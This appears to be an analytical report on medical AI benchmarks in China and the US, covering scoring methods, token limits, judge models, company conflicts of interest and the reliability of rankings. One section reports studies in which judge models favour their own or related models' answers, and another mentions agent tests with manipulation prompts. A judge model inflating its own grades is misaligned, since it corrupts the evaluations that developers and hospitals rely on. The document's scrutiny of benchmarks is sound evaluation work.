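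The platform has separate tracks for text, images and agents. The text track has 36 sets of tasks in five areas: understanding medical language, writing it, medical knowledge, complex reasoning, and safety and ethics.

To test a model on MedBench, developers can either connect it to the platform, which sends it the questions, or download the questions, run the model on their own machines and upload the answers. The answer key stays on the platform's server, and the platform draws a new selection of questions about once a quarter.

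These precautions make it hard to train a model on the answers. The upload route still depends on trust, since a developer could have doctors or a stronger model improve the answers before sending them back. Because the questions change, a two-point gap between a model tested in March and another tested in September could just mean that one set of questions was harder.

### From an open question to a score

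One MedBench question asks for the clinical signs of intestinal tuberculosis. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduce the question and one model's answer in *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*. The answer key has seven points: abdominal pain, a change in bowel habits, an abdominal mass, systemic symptoms, low-grade fever, night sweats and anaemia.

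The model listed fever, night sweats, weight loss, abdominal pain, diarrhoea, constipation and an abdominal mass. A doctor might give it six of the seven points, since only anaemia is clearly missing. A program that looked for the exact Chinese wording would find two, abdominal pain and night sweats. The model used a different word for "mass", and wrote "diarrhoea and constipation" where the key has "change in bowel habits". Recall, the share of points covered, is 86% or 29%, depending on whether synonyms count. Ding and colleagues say that version 4 converts key points to standard terms before counting them, which should bring the result closer to the doctor's.

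Version 4 also uses a judge model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and gives a whole-number mark from 0 to 5. An answer that covers most of the key points but leaves out critical details gets 3, and one that largely matches the reference gets 4. If the platform converts these marks to a 100-point scale by multiplying them by 20, the tuberculosis answer would get 60 or 80. Ding and colleagues don't explain how they combine the judge's mark with recall.

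MedBench's judge is instructed to deduct points for material that goes beyond the reference answer, in some cases even if the addition is reasonable. Under HealthBench's rubrics, by contrast, an extra paragraph can earn points. A model trained to cover everything might therefore do better on HealthBench than on MedBench.

To check the judge, the lab had a panel of 1,000 licensed medical professionals rate the answers to about 20% of the items. Agreement between the judge and the panel, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.82 "on key tasks". Kappa corrects for chance agreement: 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two would agree on a quarter of the answers by chance, a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed on about 87%. That is good, but the paper doesn't identify the key tasks or report a figure for the others.

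The platform averages scores within each task, then across the tasks in each dimension, then across the dimensions. A task with 50 questions therefore counts as much as one with 5,000 in the same dimension, and the safety and ethics dimension makes up a fifth of the overall text score.

### American models in first place

The lab ran the models itself, three times on each item.

| Track | First | Second | Third | Average |
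|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.5 | Grok 4, 60.9 | o4-mini, 56.8 | 54.1 |
| Images | GPT-5, 54.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.5 | o4-mini, 52.8 | 47.5 |
| Agents (by underlying model) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 85.3 | Gemini, 85.1 | GPT, 84.1 | 79.8 |

Claude did best on medical knowledge, writing and complex reasoning, while Grok was stronger on understanding language and checking records against rules. GPT-5 was better at recognising what a scan shows, and Claude was better at deciding what to do about it. Ding and colleagues ran no significance tests, so small differences, such as the 0.2 points between the Claude and Gemini agents, may be due to chance.

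These results make it less likely that China's national benchmark was written to keep foreign models from doing well. They are also consistent with the radiation oncology exam, where Gemini nearly matched Qwen on questions about Chinese practice.

The results don't show that American models are better at Chinese medicine than Chinese ones. Eight of the ten models listed in the paper's methods section are American: GPT-5, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 and Google's MedGemma. The two Chinese models are Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from January 2025, and HuatuoGPT-Vision 34B, from 2024. Both are vision models, so they are reasonable choices for the image track but odd ones to represent China in the text track.

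DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Baichuan-M2 were better candidates, and all three had public weights by 29 September 2025, the date of the winning version of Claude. DeepSeek-R1 matched or beat GPT-5 on other exams in Chinese, so it could plausibly have placed near the top of MedBench's text track.

Ding and colleagues mention 15 models in the abstract but only ten in the methods section. They may have counted agents as well, since the paper gives five examples of models that the lab turned into agents, but they don't say so. If there were five other models instead, some may have been Chinese, and their scores would show how far they were behind Claude, which came first.

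### The 512-token limit

The lab limited every answer to 512 tokens, which is several hundred Chinese characters or fewer than 400 English words. It also limited the prompt and any earlier conversation to 2,048 tokens. The models had no tools and couldn't search for information.

Doctors might welcome the short answers. Chen Xiuyuan, a chest surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital, told Yicai that doctors have the energy to read answers of 400 or 500 characters, but that answers of several thousand have almost no practical value in the clinic.

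However, a token limit cuts the answer off at token 512 rather than making the model write concisely. If a model explains the possible causes of a patient's chest pain and puts the advice to call an ambulance at the end, the cutoff could remove that advice and lose the model points, although a user without the limit would have seen it. Asking every model for an answer of at most 400 characters would have been a better test of brevity.

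The token limit is a bigger problem for models that reason at length before they answer. MedBench's limit is a quarter of the one that probably held back DeepSeek-R1 in Tseng and colleagues' test. If the lab had tested R1 under these settings, it would often have run out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, and its score might have been misleadingly low.

It is less clear how the limit affected the American models. Anthropic's programming interface requires a budget of at least 1,024 tokens for Claude's extended reasoning, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have answered without it. Grok 4 and o4-mini, which came second and third, always reason before answering. Their hidden reasoning may not have counted towards the 512 tokens, which would have given them more room than Claude. If it did count, they might have scored higher with a looser limit.

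GPT-5 ranked below o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, on text. The settings explain this more easily than medical ability does. Ding and colleagues also report using a temperature of 0.7 for every model, but OpenAI's interface doesn't normally let users change the temperature of GPT-5 or o4-mini, so the settings can't have been quite as uniform as the paper suggests.

The lab could test how much the limit matters by repeating the text track with limits of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens and reporting how many answers each limit cut off. The limit would be a minor flaw if the order of the models stayed the same, but if R1 or GPT-5 rose sharply, the published ranking would partly reflect how briefly each model reasons.

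### Safety scores and the gain from agents

The plain models averaged 18.4 on safety and ethics, and the agents 73.4. Ding and colleagues write that both groups did "the same tasks", and conclude that agent software, with its safety checks and controls on tool use, is associated with much safer behaviour.

The paper's methods section contradicts this. The text track has its own safety and ethics test sets, while the agents' safety score comes from two others, MedShield and MedDefend, which use ethically sensitive prompts and attempts to manipulate the agent. A question about patient consent and a trick prompt test different things, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure what the agent software added.

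The 18.4 is also suspiciously low. In an earlier round of MedBench tests in 2024, Jiang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 80% on safety and ethics, using multiple-choice questions with up to five options. If version 4 uses similar questions, guessing would score about 20%, and it is hard to believe that frontier models would do worse than that.

The scoring rule might explain part of this. Version 4 shuffles the options of each single-choice question and gives credit only if the model picks the right answer in every order. If a model had a 71% chance of being right in each of five orders, independently, it would get all five right only 18% of the time (0.71⁵ = 0.18). Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the penalty is usually much smaller. The models in the 2024 tests were consistent on 79% of the safety questions when the options were reordered.

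Answer format could also affect the scores. A model that starts its answer to a sensitive question with a long warning might reach the 512-token limit before it gives a letter, leaving the platform with no valid answer to mark. Agent software can check the format and try again. This would be useful in a hospital system that expects structured output, but a higher score gained this way wouldn't mean the agent had better ethical judgement.

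Safety accounts for about 8 points of the 26-point overall gap between plain models and agents. The plain models' text score is the average of five dimensions, and the agent score is the average of six. Without safety, the plain models' average rises from 54.1 to about 63 and the agents' from 79.8 to about 81, which reduces the gap to 18 points.

Even the 18 points can't be attributed to the agent software, because the other tasks also differ between the tracks. In the text track, models extract facts from records or answer medical questions, while in the agent track they break a goal into steps, query databases, remember long conversations and consult other agents. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the agent track favours agents because it relies heavily on tools.

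The settings must have differed as well. Some agents scored near the maximum on long documents and conversations, which would hardly be possible if they could process only 2,048 tokens. The paper doesn't specify the agents' limits, tools or safety checks, so a hospital couldn't use it to reproduce the best agent.

ChatGPT for Clinicians scored nearly 11 points higher than plain GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional. This gap gives a better idea of what such software can add, because both did the same tasks. MedBench could make a similar comparison by testing each model on the text track's safety questions with and without the agent software, using the same length limit and scoring.

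Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests of agents should cover clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources, as well as the final output. MedBench covers some of this with its tasks on planning and tool use. But an agent that resists every trick prompt in MedDefend would get the same safety score even if it ordered three unnecessary scans before reaching a correct diagnosis.

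### Where Chinese models lose points

Jiang and colleagues analyzed errors made by ten of the highest-ranked models on MedBench from June to December 2024. Nine were Chinese and the other was GPT-4. Three experts sorted the faulty answers to open questions into eight types. Six of the seven researchers work at the laboratory that runs MedBench.

| Dimension | Average accuracy | Most common error | Share of errors |
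|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 86% | Omission | 44.4% |
| Writing medical text | 76% | Hallucination | 64.0% |
| Understanding medical text | 71% | Omission | 34.3% |
| Complex reasoning | 72% | Omission | 96.3% |

The last figure is the share of reasoning errors that were omissions (858 of 891). The abstract calls it a "staggering" omission rate in reasoning tasks, but it doesn't measure how often the models left something out. MedBench scores open answers by how many key points they cover, so an answer that loses points has usually omitted something.

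Some of the examples show weaknesses that would matter in a clinic. In one, a seven-year-old had jaundice, fever and abdominal pain, and a CT scan showed a hugely enlarged bile duct. The expected diagnosis was congenital dilatation of the bile duct, but the model diagnosed a blocked duct and mentioned a congenital abnormality only as one of several possible causes. In another, a model turned an online consultation about a four-month-old baby into a medical record. It wrote that the baby had no notable past illnesses although nobody had mentioned past illnesses, so a doctor reading the record later might assume that a colleague had asked.

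Other examples point to flaws in the answer key. One task asked models to sort medical terms under fixed headings. The key put a mutation in the FMR-1 gene under "symptoms and signs", and the model lost credit for adding a new heading, "gene", which broke the required format but was more accurate. The experts also classed an answer about a shortage of white blood cells as a hallucination, although its most obvious fault was omitting the threshold that defines the condition. Jiang and colleagues accept that some of their error types overlap.

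The paper's accuracy figures and error counts also can't describe the same set of responses. It lists 3,703 responses on medical knowledge, with 86% accuracy, but then counts 3,703 errors in the same dimension. The response and error counts are identical for writing, understanding and reasoning too. Readers therefore can't use these figures to work out how often each kind of error occurs.

The models are also old. Jiang and colleagues submitted the paper in October 2025 and published it in July 2026, about two years after the tests began. The list includes AntAngelMed, whose public version only came out in December 2025, so the tests must have used an earlier model of that name. The paper gives no separate scores for GPT-4, so it can't show whether Chinese models make different mistakes from American ones.

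### Rankings since November 2025

Chinese companies have announced several first places on MedBench since version 4 came out. 环球网's *微医医疗大模型领跑MedBench 4.0综合榜单* (2026) reported that the model from WeDoctor, an online healthcare company, led the overall list. In July, 中金在线's *云知声U2-med系列模型再夺 MedBench 5.0 双冠！以顶尖AI筑基智能向善* (2026) reported two first places for the speech-recognition company Unisound, and 中华网's *WAIC 前夕迎来里程碑突破！缘启智慧 MentX-2.0 登顶 MedBench，解锁全场景临床 AI 能力* (2026) reported one for the model MentX-2.0. In October, DoNews' *星火医疗大模型V3.7登顶MedBench5.0评测，病历生成合理率提升至85%* reported another for iFlytek.

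| Reported | List | First place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Version 4, overall and images | WeDoctor | – |
| July 2026 | Version 5, agents and core text | Unisound U2-Med | – |
| July 2026 | All modalities | MentX-2.0 | 60.8 |
| October 2026 | Version 5, agents | iFlytek Spark Medical V3.7 | 99.6 |

All four announcements rely on the companies' own claims. Several companies can come first because MedBench has several lists and keeps updating them. WeDoctor, for example, ranked first for images but only in the top three for text and agents. The MentX announcement gives four single-task scores, from 73.7 to 93.1, all well above the model's overall score of 60.8. The model must therefore have scored much lower on the tasks that the announcement leaves out.

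MentX's 60.8 is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 54.9 from November because the questions changed in the meantime. According to 第一财经's *中文医疗大模型评测基准MedBench升级至5.0版本* (2026), version 5 added tests for individual specialties, tests of basic "atomic" skills and checks for hallucinations. A direct comparison would need a current American model on the same list in the same quarter. iFlytek says its model beat leading Chinese and foreign models on core tasks, but the report doesn't name those models.

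A high rank may also help a company with the authorities. 第一财经 reports that Shanghai's internet regulator and health commission have designated MedBench for advance technical testing of medical AI applications. Developers therefore have a good reason to prepare specifically for MedBench, as Baichuan did for tests marked with rubrics.

iFlytek's 99.6 suggests that the agent list may soon stop being useful for comparing the best models. If the scale still ends at 100, a better agent could gain at most 0.4 points. The high score doesn't mean the work itself is nearly perfect, either. In the same announcement, iFlytek said that 85% of the medical records its model now drafts from start to finish are reasonable, which leaves about one in seven that are not.

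## Benchmarks built by the companies that compete on them

Medlinker, Baichuan, Ant and OpenAI have each published their own medical benchmark, whereas the companies competing for first place on MedBench don't write its questions. All but Ant tested their own models, and each model came first on its company's benchmark. These benchmarks cover more of a doctor's work than an exam does. But the developer chooses the questions, marking scheme, rival models and settings, and any of these choices can favour its own model even if everyone involved is honest.

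### CSEDB and its risk weights

CSEDB (Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark) is the most thoroughly documented of the Chinese companies' tests. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, December 2025) uses it to compare six models, tested in May and June 2025. Medlinker's MedGPT won by a wide margin.

CSEDB has 2,069 open questions from 26 hospital departments. The team drafted them, and 32 specialists revised them and wrote the standards for marking the answers. Each question tests one of 30 criteria. Seventeen criteria concern safety, such as spotting a lethal drug interaction, and 13 concern effectiveness, such as planning follow-up visits.

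Seven senior clinicians rated the criteria, and their ratings became weights from 1 to 5. Recognising life-threatening symptoms has a weight of 5, and interpreting a test report has a weight of 1. A model's total score is

sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

where the score for each question lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a test has as many questions of weight 5 as of weight 1, and a model averages 0.2 on the first kind and 0.9 on the second. Its unweighted average is 0.55. Its weighted score is (5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 6, or 0.32, so good explanations of test reports can't hide the fact that it misses heart attacks.

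Some criteria allow partial credit. If a question about a patient with kidney disease has three marking rules worth 5, 4 and 3 points, an answer that meets only the 5-point rule, by identifying the main contraindication, gets 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42. On other criteria, an answer gets either 1 or 0.

This difference complicates two of the paper's main findings. The six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, and they did 13.3% worse on questions of weight 4 or 5 than on the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' safety lags behind their capability. But in their table, 15 of the 17 safety criteria are all-or-nothing, including every criterion with a weight of 4 or 5, compared with only 3 of the 13 effectiveness criteria. (Their text gives the numbers as eight and five.) A half-right answer can get 0.5 on a graded criterion but 0 on an all-or-nothing one, so stricter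 marking may explain part of both gaps.

### MedGPT's lead

MedGPT scored 15.3% higher than the runner-up overall and 19.8% higher on safety. The preprint *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores on all 30 criteria, and MedGPT came first or joint first on 29 of them.

| Criterion (weight) | MedGPT | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
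|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening symptoms (5) | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Lethal drug interactions (5) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Severe allergies (5) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Dose calculation (4) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Vaccine contraindications (3) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Diagnosing common diseases (3) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
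| Differential diagnosis (3) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Combining treatments (3) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

MedGPT would still rank first if all 30 criteria counted equally, with an average of 0.88, and DeepSeek-R1 would come second with 0.76. MedGPT's lead is largest where a detail in the patient's history, such as an allergy or another medicine, makes an ordinary treatment dangerous. Wang and colleagues credit training that focused on risk and used safety material organised as decision trees.

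MedGPT's answers were also more consistent. Each model answered 60 of the questions ten times, and the researchers averaged its worst score on each question. MedGPT did best on this measure, losing about a third of its score, while Gemini and Qwen lost two thirds. Even so, a user who got one of MedGPT's worst answers would see a much weaker model than the headline score suggests.

MedGPT's lead nearly disappeared on HealthBench Consensus, a test that Medlinker didn't build. MedGPT scored 90.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.3. Most good models get similar scores on this test, so MedGPT could still be better at the dangerous cases that CSEDB emphasises. But the HealthBench result doesn't support a general lead of 15%.

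The language of the questions explains little of MedGPT's lead. After professional translators put 210 of the questions into English, MedGPT scored lower but still led by about 10%.

### Claude's scores near zero

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 0.00 and 0.37 on every criterion. Taken literally, its scores mean that it failed to diagnose common diseases nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe, because the model was at most four months old and later Anthropic models came first on MedBench's text track and third in Ant's own benchmark.

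Neither the preprint nor the published article explains the low scores. Possible causes include refusals, formatting errors and answers that the software cut off.

Claude's scores are consistent with incomplete answers. Going by the table of criteria, it averaged 0.29 on criteria that allowed partial credit and 0.10 on all-or-nothing ones. An answer that stops halfway can earn partial credit but will usually fail an all-or-nothing criterion. Wang and colleagues say they kept every setting except temperature at its default. However, Anthropic's own API has no default for the maximum length of an answer, so either the testers or a service between them and Anthropic must have set one. A low limit would produce this pattern, but so would answers that were complete but too brief.

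Reading 50 of Claude's answers would probably settle the question. Until someone does, CSEDB provides no usable evidence about Claude. The fault, if there was one, also lowers the 57.2% average that the paper reports for all six models, which would be about 65% without Claude. The same problem could have affected other models less visibly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.25 on lethal drug interactions is also surprisingly low.

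### The people, judge and prompts behind CSEDB

Nine of the paper's 38 authors work for Medlinker, as the preprint discloses. These nine include four of the six people who ran the experiment and all four who drafted the paper. The other authors are mostly hospital doctors, who declared no conflicts of interest. Senior clinicians set the scoring weights, which limited the company's influence on the scoring.

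Medlinker still helped design the test. Three medical informatics experts helped propose the criteria and checked every question before it was accepted. They were apparently Medlinker employees, because the statement of contributions credits three of the company's staff with that kind of work. The name of the MedGPT version tested, MG-0623, suggests a date of 23 June, near the end of the test period. The paper describes no barrier between the people who prepared the questions and those who trained MedGPT.

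DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers and was also one of the models tested. Wang and colleagues chose it as the marker because it was cheap and fast, and checked its verdicts against those of four oncologists on 411 marking criteria. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well two markers agree on the criteria an answer meets and on those it fails. Guessing would score about 0.5. The oncologists averaged 0.625 with one another, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601 against the oncologists.

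DeepSeek-R1, the judge, agreed with the oncologists almost as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.42 versus 0.45), but their own agreement was low compared with the 0.82 that MedBench reports for its key tasks. The check also covered only oncology. In 22 of the 26 departments, a single specialist set the marking standards, and a colleague might have set different ones.

The ranking changed little when other models judged the answers. GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 put the six models in the same order as DeepSeek-R1 did, and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 swapped only two adjacent models. If DeepSeek-R1 favoured its own answers, that bias would have narrowed MedGPT's lead.

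The size of the lead is less certain. Scores from different judges differed by an average of at least 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues call this small, but it is nearly twice the 0.12 gap between MedGPT and DeepSeek-R1. The figure's narrow margin of error suggests that it describes single answers, in which case much of the difference could cancel out over 2,069 questions.

Better instructions also raised DeepSeek-R1's score. The researchers wrote a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before each question, to make it give structured answers and pay attention to risks. They developed the prompt on 120 questions, then tested it, unchanged, on 60 others. Safety improved significantly on both sets, but effectiveness improved significantly only on the first. The prompt helped with 18 of the 30 criteria.

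In the main comparison, the general models had no such instructions. MedGPT is a finished medical service, so it may have had similar ones built in. In that case, part of its lead would come from a page of text that any hospital could give to DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the full test with the same prompt for all five general models would show how much of the lead remains.

Medlinker has put the test materials and analysis code online, so outsiders can repeat most of the comparison. However, they need Medlinker's help with the most important part, running MedGPT, because the model's weights are closed.

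### ScanBench

Baichuan built ScanBench to test whole consultations, which it had trained M3 to conduct. *Baichuan-M3* describes a benchmark of 303 cases from 12 departments. More than a third of the cases are from general practice. Rheumatology has six and geriatrics has two, too few to compare models in those fields.

Each case has three stages:

- The model interviews a simulated patient. GPT-4.1 checks how many points on a checklist it covers, about 29 for each case. Baichuan marked roughly half of them as critical.
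- The model chooses laboratory tests and scans from 38 categories. It loses marks for missing useful tests and for ordering unnecessary ones, and essential tests count for more.
- The model names a diagnosis, which a program compares with the correct one in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. A diagnosis from the wrong branch of the classification costs points.

M3 came first in all three stages, with 74.9 for the interview, 72.1 for the tests and 74.4 for the diagnosis. Its interview score was 12.4 points above GPT-5.2-High's, a gap too large to be due to chance with 303 cases. It was also more than 20 points above the score of doctors from leading hospitals who had at least five years' experience. M3 scored 75.8 on recognising danger signs, compared with 40.1 for the doctors.

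The doctors' low scores could mean that they miss things, or that the checklist covers more than a good consultation needs. A doctor who is confident of the diagnosis after ten questions has little reason to cover 29 points. M3 also beat the doctors at diagnosis, which suggests that its extra questions were useful. But unlike the doctors, M3 had been trained for this format.

Longer interviews alone wouldn't have let GPT-5.2-High catch up with M3. *Baichuan-M3* shows that most models soon reached a similar level at clarifying the main symptom. M3 then kept finding related symptoms as the conversation went on, while GPT-5.2-High's score for recognising danger stayed at around 0.5. GPT-5.2-High might have done better if instructed to ask about warning signs, past illnesses and family history before giving advice. Because prompts affected results on CSEDB, this is worth testing before anyone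 attributes the whole gap to medical training.

Baichuan removed some easy points from the checklist, such as those for repeating the patient's age and sex, so a model can't raise its score with a standard introduction. It also said in February 2026 that it would release the dataset. The weights of M3, the winning model, are already public, so an outsider who had the cases and the patient simulator could rerun the whole comparison.

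### Ant's MLB and InclusionMed

Ant's MLB (Medical LLM Benchmark) is unusual because none of the models tested was Ant's. *MLB* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models on 4,250 questions, and Kimi-K2 ranked first. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Overall | Medical knowledge | Safety and ethics | Understanding records | Services for patients | Support for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
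| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 77.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 61.3 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 53.3 | 71.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.5 | 76.4 | 73.7 | 88.8 | 58.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 72.1 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 72.0 | 65.3 | 90.6 | 83.6 | 49.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.9 | 52.0 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 32.6 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.5 | 49.3 | 73.6 | 85.9 | 44.8 | 73.7 |

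Baichuan-M2, a direct competitor of Ant's medical models, had the best safety score. The four best models overall scored within 3.5 points of one another.

He and colleagues put most emphasis on the low scores for patient services, which include explaining test reports and sending people to the right department. They see these scores as a sign of a gap between medical knowledge and practical use. However, the tasks were multiple-choice, and a model got credit only if it chose the right answer three times with the options in different orders. The researchers also chose the questions so that a planned share would be hard. Scores within one column are therefore comparable, but low scores in the patient-services column don't prove that patients are harder to serve than doctors.

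Ant has a stake in the benchmark even though none of its models are in it. Most of the authors work for the company, and others work for the health information centre in Zhejiang that helped make AntAngelMed, the medical model Ant released a few weeks before the paper appeared. The team drew on patient records and online consultations, and 300 licensed doctors reviewed the material. The team owns 17 of the 22 datasets, so outsiders can rerun only a small part of the test. If Ant later uses those datasets to choose between versions of its own model and then publishes a high MLB score, nobody outside could check how much that selection raised the score.

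Ant's LingSante scored below four closed models on InclusionMed, a benchmark that shares part of its name with Ant's inclusionAI. Readers would need to know who wrote the test, where its cases came from and how the judge scored the answers to tell what this result means for diagnosis.

### Judge models and their own answers

Most of these tests use a language model as a judge, and sometimes the judge grades its own answers or those of a closely related model. Studies outside medicine give some reason for concern. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early Claude model about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to prove a general bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery,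 Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes training models to recognise their own summaries and reports that the better a model became at this, the more it preferred them.

MLB shows slight signs of the same preference. Two copies of GPT-4o scored the open-ended answers, and a doctor stepped in when their scores were far apart. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. It ranked eighth overall but fourth at supporting doctors, a category with only open-ended tasks and the only one in which it beat GPT-5. But it also ranked eighth on safety and ethics, where three of the four datasets were scored the same way, so self-preference can't have had a large effect everywhere.

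A model might also score higher on questions that it helped write. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated MLB's new multiple-choice questions on knowledge and patient services, and the first two were also tested. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on knowledge, which is consistent with such an advantage, but Qwen3-235B scored lowest of all ten models on patient services.

A judge model might favour another company's model if training has made the two similar. Baichuan-M2 learned its reasoning largely from examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, so a DeepSeek judge might prefer its style. Baichuan avoided the simplest form of bias on ScanBench by using a rival's model, GPT-4.1, as the judge instead of its own. If GPT-4.1 favoured OpenAI's answers, that would have helped GPT-5.2-High and made M3's lead look smaller.

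Judges also differ in how strict they are. To settle disputed cases, Ant trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on 19,000 expert verdicts. He et al. then compared it with general models on 596 disputed questions that it hadn't seen in training. The last column assumes the paper's recall figure refers to points the doctors awarded.

| Judge | Agreement with doctors | Kappa | Share of doctors' points it also awarded |
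|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, trained by Ant | 92.1% | 0.81 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 0.67 | 97% |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.1% | 0.50 | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.7% | 0.55 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 0.49 | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 71.0% | 0.42 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 0.38 | 54% |

GPT-5 was the most capable general model in many other tests, but its grades matched the doctors' least here. On these difficult cases, it withheld nearly half the points that the doctors awarded, while DeepSeek-V3 withheld 3%. The same answers could score 70 with one judge and 50 with another without any favouritism, so scores from different judges are not comparable. Within one test, a strict judge affects every model alike, unless it is strict about something that one model does more often, such as leaving a point implicit.

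### OpenAI's tests

HealthBench raises the same questions about conflicts of interest. OpenAI recruited the doctors, ran the first comparison and used its GPT-4.1 as the judge, and its o3 came first. Another OpenAI product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, came first on HealthBench Professional.

| Test | Who wrote it | Who ran it | Main judge | Winner | Can outsiders rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
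| CSEDB | Medlinker staff and hospital specialists | Mostly Medlinker staff | DeepSeek-R1 | MedGPT (Medlinker) | Yes, except for MedGPT |
| ScanBench | Baichuan | Baichuan | GPT-4.1 for interviews | M3 (Baichuan) | Once the cases are public |
| MLB | Ant and partners, with 300 doctors reviewing | Ant and partners | Answer keys and GPT-4o | Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | Only the 5 public datasets |
| HealthBench | OpenAI, with 262 doctors | OpenAI, later also rivals | GPT-4.1 | o3 (OpenAI) | Yes |

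The main difference is that OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and rubrics, and competitors have used them for more than a year. This let Baichuan report that M3 had beaten GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's own test. No American company has had a comparable chance on MLB. Publishing the questions creates a risk of contamination, but it lets outsiders find faults in the benchmark.

HealthBench's use of GPT-4.1 as its judge remains a weakness. It is slightly reassuring that when GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each judged CSEDB, both ranked DeepSeek-R1 above OpenAI's o3. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing HealthBench scores from two or three judges made by other companies, as Wang and colleagues did for CSEDB.

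### The case for tests built by developers

Developers can pay for work that few universities could afford. Medlinker brought together specialists from 26 departments, and Ant and OpenAI each recruited hundreds of doctors. Companies that run online clinics also have access to real consultations, including the vague and contradictory details that exam writers leave out.

Companies can test models faster, too. Baichuan tested M3 on complete consultations within about two months of GPT-5.2's release, while the study of errors on MedBench took about two years. A developer also knows what its model is supposed to do. Exams didn't measure history-taking, so Baichuan had to build a test for it or release M3 without one.

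Universities with their own hospitals can match some of this. The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* describes MedAgentBench, which has 300 tasks in a simulated record system with more than 700,000 data points from Stanford's hospital. The best model completed about 70% of the tasks. Stanford researchers also worked with clinicians and administrators to build MedHELM, a broader medical benchmark. Stanford HAI's *holistic evaluation of large language models for medical applications* lists Microsoft's health division as part of the team. Microsoft sells medical AI and is a major investor in OpenAI, so a university benchmark can also have a commercial partner with an interest in the results.

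A company could keep control of its test and still remove some of the doubt about the results by letting each rival choose its own model's settings, within a common limit on cost and length, and showing the rival a sample of that model's answers before publication. If Medlinker had sent Anthropic 20 of Claude's answers, Anthropic could have said whether a setting had caused Claude's score of 0.01 on lethal drug interactions.

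## Clinical studies that set DeepSeek against ChatGPT

Hospital doctors have published hundreds of comparisons, mostly between DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The doctors usually have no model to sell. A study needs little more than chatbot accounts and a few colleagues' time. The doctors write questions or take cases from their wards and give them to two or more models. Colleagues then rate each answer for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. In a *blinded* study, the raters don't know which model wrote which answer.

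Most of these papers report a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

### The count of wins and losses

*Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 353 original journal articles published between 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and the end of November 2025. Of these, 283 compared DeepSeek with other models, mainly ChatGPT. DeepSeek did better in 126 (45%) and worse in 73 (26%), and 84 (30%) had no clear winner.

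This count weights every study equally, whether it used a dozen questions or several hundred patients, and whether the lead was narrow or wide. It also combines different models under the name DeepSeek. R1 appears in 197 of the 353 papers and V3 in 114, while 61 papers don't specify a version.

Two reviewers sorted the articles into three tiers of quality, and a third settled disagreements. They placed only 24 (7%) in the top tier, mostly studies that tested the model on new cases as they came in or confirmed the results on outside data. One of these used 300 liver lesions from old records and 126 new ones, and found that DeepSeek-V3 classified them better than junior radiologists and about as well as senior ones. Another 94 articles were of moderate quality. The remaining 235 (67%) relied largely on exam questions, simulated cases or old records from a single hospital.

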